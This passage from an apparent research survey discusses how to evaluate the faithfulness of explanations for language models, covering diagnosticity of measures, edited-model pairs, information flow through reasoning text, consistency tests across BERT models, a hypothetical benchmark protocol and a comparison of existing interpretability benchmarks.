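Computing diagnosticity requires pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful, but researchers lack this knowledge. Chan and colleagues used random scores as the less faithful explanation and the output of LIME, word deletion or a gradient method as the more faithful one. They proved that if each pair is in the right order with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the result is within $\varepsilon$ of the true diagnosticity. However, they had to assume that $\varepsilon$ was small.

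Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had the highest diagnosticity of the six measures tested, while one measure based on changes in the predicted class scored below 0.1. The formula counts ties as failures, so such a low score doesn't mean that the measure favours random explanations. Suppose removing the top-ranked token changes the class in 10 percent of texts for a real method and in 2 percent for random scores. A yes-or-no measure of such changes carries some information, but its diagnosticity can't exceed 0.10. Counting each tie as half a success would give about 0.54, slightly better than chance.

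Beating random scores is also a low standard. It doesn't show that a measure can be used to choose between ALTI and DecompX, or that it would give a low score to a ranking by position. LIME and word deletion alter the text much as comprehensiveness does, so they may score well on it for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Results vary between studies, too. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports average diagnosticities of only 0.394 and 0.349 for normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and 0.529 and 0.462 for versions that take the sizes of the importance scores into account. Diagnosticity depended more on the task than on which explanation method supplied the pairs.

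In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created pairs of edited language models that gave the same answer for different reasons. This gave them better grounds for knowing which explanations were faithful. For example, one model is edited to include the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful only to the first model.

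None of the seven measures scored significantly above 0.50 in all eight cases (four tasks with two models each). The most reliable measure, which paraphrases the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes, scored between 0.51 and 0.61 and was significantly above 0.50 in five cases. Ties again had a large effect. A measure that replaces the reasoning with dots scored 0.008 on fact-checking as a yes-or-no test, but 0.824 when it used the change in the model's prediction score.

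Zaman and Srivastava also checked whether the edits had worked by testing whether the supposedly faithful explanation was the more probable one under the edited model. It nearly always was for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies. Many of the analogy labels may therefore have been wrong, which makes one measure's score of 0.939 on that task hard to interpret.

Another way to test a measure is to compare it with outside evidence. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) studied the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. They measured to what extent information from the prompt reached the answer through this text instead of bypassing it. They gave two models questions with hints and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four other language models, acting as judges, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 89.4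 percent of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3 percent for a DeepSeek-R1 model. Measures based on entropy and gradients correctly ranked Qwen as more faithful. Another measure, based on how much the answer's probabilities change when the answer can't attend to the reasoning, ranked the DeepSeek model as more faithful by a statistically significant margin.

With only two models, a useless measure has an even chance of ranking them correctly, so the successes are weak evidence. The failure is also less clear than it looks, because the failed measure tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning text, while acknowledging a hint shows whether the text reveals what influenced the answer. Jia and colleagues themselves treat these properties as logically independent.

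Both studies concern explanations in words, so their results don't apply to token scores or routes, but their methods carry over. For flow explanations, researchers could build two models that use different routes but give the same output on every input, including altered ones. The correct route for one model would be a wrong explanation of the other. The two models have to differ internally while reading the same text, so adding a false fact to the prompt, as Zaman and Srivastava did in their main experiments, wouldn't be enough.

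These pairs would expose a limit of every measure that uses only outputs. Comprehensiveness, for example, would give the higher score to the same explanation for both models, so it would be right for only one of them. With ties counted as half, its diagnosticity for routes would be exactly 0.5, even if it tests token contributions well.

### Why consistency is not faithfulness

In the robustness test by Ferrando and colleagues, ALTI's explanations varied less than those of the gradient methods across ten BERT models with different starting weights. Besides rank correlation, they used the Jaccard similarity between the sets $A$ and $B$ of tokens in the top quarter of each ranking:

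$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For a text of 20 tokens, each set contains five tokens. Two sets that share four tokens have a similarity of 4/6 = 0.67, while pairs of random sets average about 0.15.

The test follows the principle that models with identical outputs should get identical attributions. That principle is reasonable for claims about how the output responds to changes in the input, but not for claims about routes or content. If the ten models use different routes, a faithful route explanation should differ between them. ALTI also stops before the classification head, so its explanations can't reflect differences there. This may have made the explanations more alike.

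A more informative test would compare differences between models' explanations with measured differences between the models themselves. If replacing "amusing" changes the output of one model but not another, their explanations should differ on that word. High consistency between explanations supports a method only when the models work alike.

### A possible protocol

The requirements could fit together in the following hypothetical design.

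**Models.** The designers train 40 pairs of small decoders with layer normalisation to read A B C A and output B. In one model of each pair, B's content goes directly to the last position, while in the other it goes through C. Extending InterpBench's training procedure to connections between positions might produce such pairs. The designers confirm each route by blocking its connections, check that the paired models agree on altered texts, and keep half the pairs hidden for the final test. They also add three natural decoders from different families.

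**Tasks.** The natural models choose verbs, read values from a list and complete indirect-object sentences. In the verb task, the subject and the attractor vary independently in grammatical number. In the indirect-object task, some counterfactuals change the repeated name and others change "Mary", so the test covers both redirected attention and copied content.

The benchmark collects each method's explanations as token scores for value-path effects, attention-pattern effects or both. If a method is meant to identify routes, the benchmark also collects a ranking of connections. It scores each method only on the claims made for it. The controls are random scores, a ranking by position, explanations from other texts, and the partner model's route.

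To test a method, the evaluators replace each of 12 tokens in every prompt several times with comparable tokens, then correlate the average effects with the scores the method gave those tokens. For the constructed models, they check whether each explanation fits the route in its own model better than the route in the paired model. For the natural models, they patch the claimed connections and an equal number of random connections from the same layers. They do this once with later components free to respond and once with those components fixed.

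A sound benchmark would define which results count against a method. A token claim fails if the 95 percent interval for the method's lead over the best control includes zero. With 12 tokens per prompt and 400 independent prompts, this interval would extend about 0.04 either side of the measured lead if the method's and the control's rankings were unrelated to each other and to the measured effects. A route claim fails if the method correctly matches explanations to models in too few pairs. With 20 hidden pairs, the threshold could be 15 correct matches, which guessing would reach only 2 percent of the time. A method that passes on constructed models but does no better than random connections on natural ones is supported only on the constructed models.

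### What existing benchmarks provide

The table compares the agreement dataset from Arras and colleagues, InterpBench and the circuit track of MIB with these requirements.

| Requirement | Agreement dataset | InterpBench | MIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the claim | Partly: importance for the choice of verb, without separating content from effect | Yes: which components form the circuit | Yes: separate scores for performance and for closeness to the model |
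| Ground truth matches a flow claim | Partly: the verb's subject, but no route | Partly: components, but no token scores | Partly: connections between components, but no token positions |
| Checks that the model uses it | No: checks only that the answer is correct | Yes: by intervention | Yes: by intervention |
| Constructed and natural models, including decoders | Partly: natural only, with decoders | Partly: constructed only | Yes |
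| Separates value paths from attention-pattern effects | No | No | No |
| Random and deliberately wrong explanations | Partly: random only | Partly: labels components outside the circuit, which could supply wrong explanations | Partly: random only |
| Results by task and model, with uncertainty | Partly: by model, for one task | Partly: by task, with a significance test for one comparison of methods | Partly: by task and model, but no intervals in the main results |
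| Hidden test data | No | No: models and labels are public | Yes |

MIB meets the most requirements, but it lacks token positions, which matter most for flow explanations. The agreement dataset would be easier to improve, because researchers could swap the subject and the attractor in its sentences and measure the effects on each model.

### Can one benchmark suit every use?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right test of faithfulness depends on what an explanation is for. A clinician may need to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, while a developer may be looking for the misleading feature behind an error. They also point out that a reliable measure can test the wrong requirement. A measure with perfect diagnosticity for token contributions would not help someone who needs to know which attention head to change.

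This is a strong argument against a single overall ranking, but a benchmark can report separate results for separate claims. MIB does so with its two scores for circuits, which Mueller and colleagues consider valid for different goals. Someone still has to choose the tasks, and good results on tasks about verbs and names are weak evidence about a model that reads long patient records. A hospital would need to repeat the tests on its own model and documents. However, some failures matter for any use. If a method reports the same route for two models known to use different routes, at least one of those explanations is wrong.
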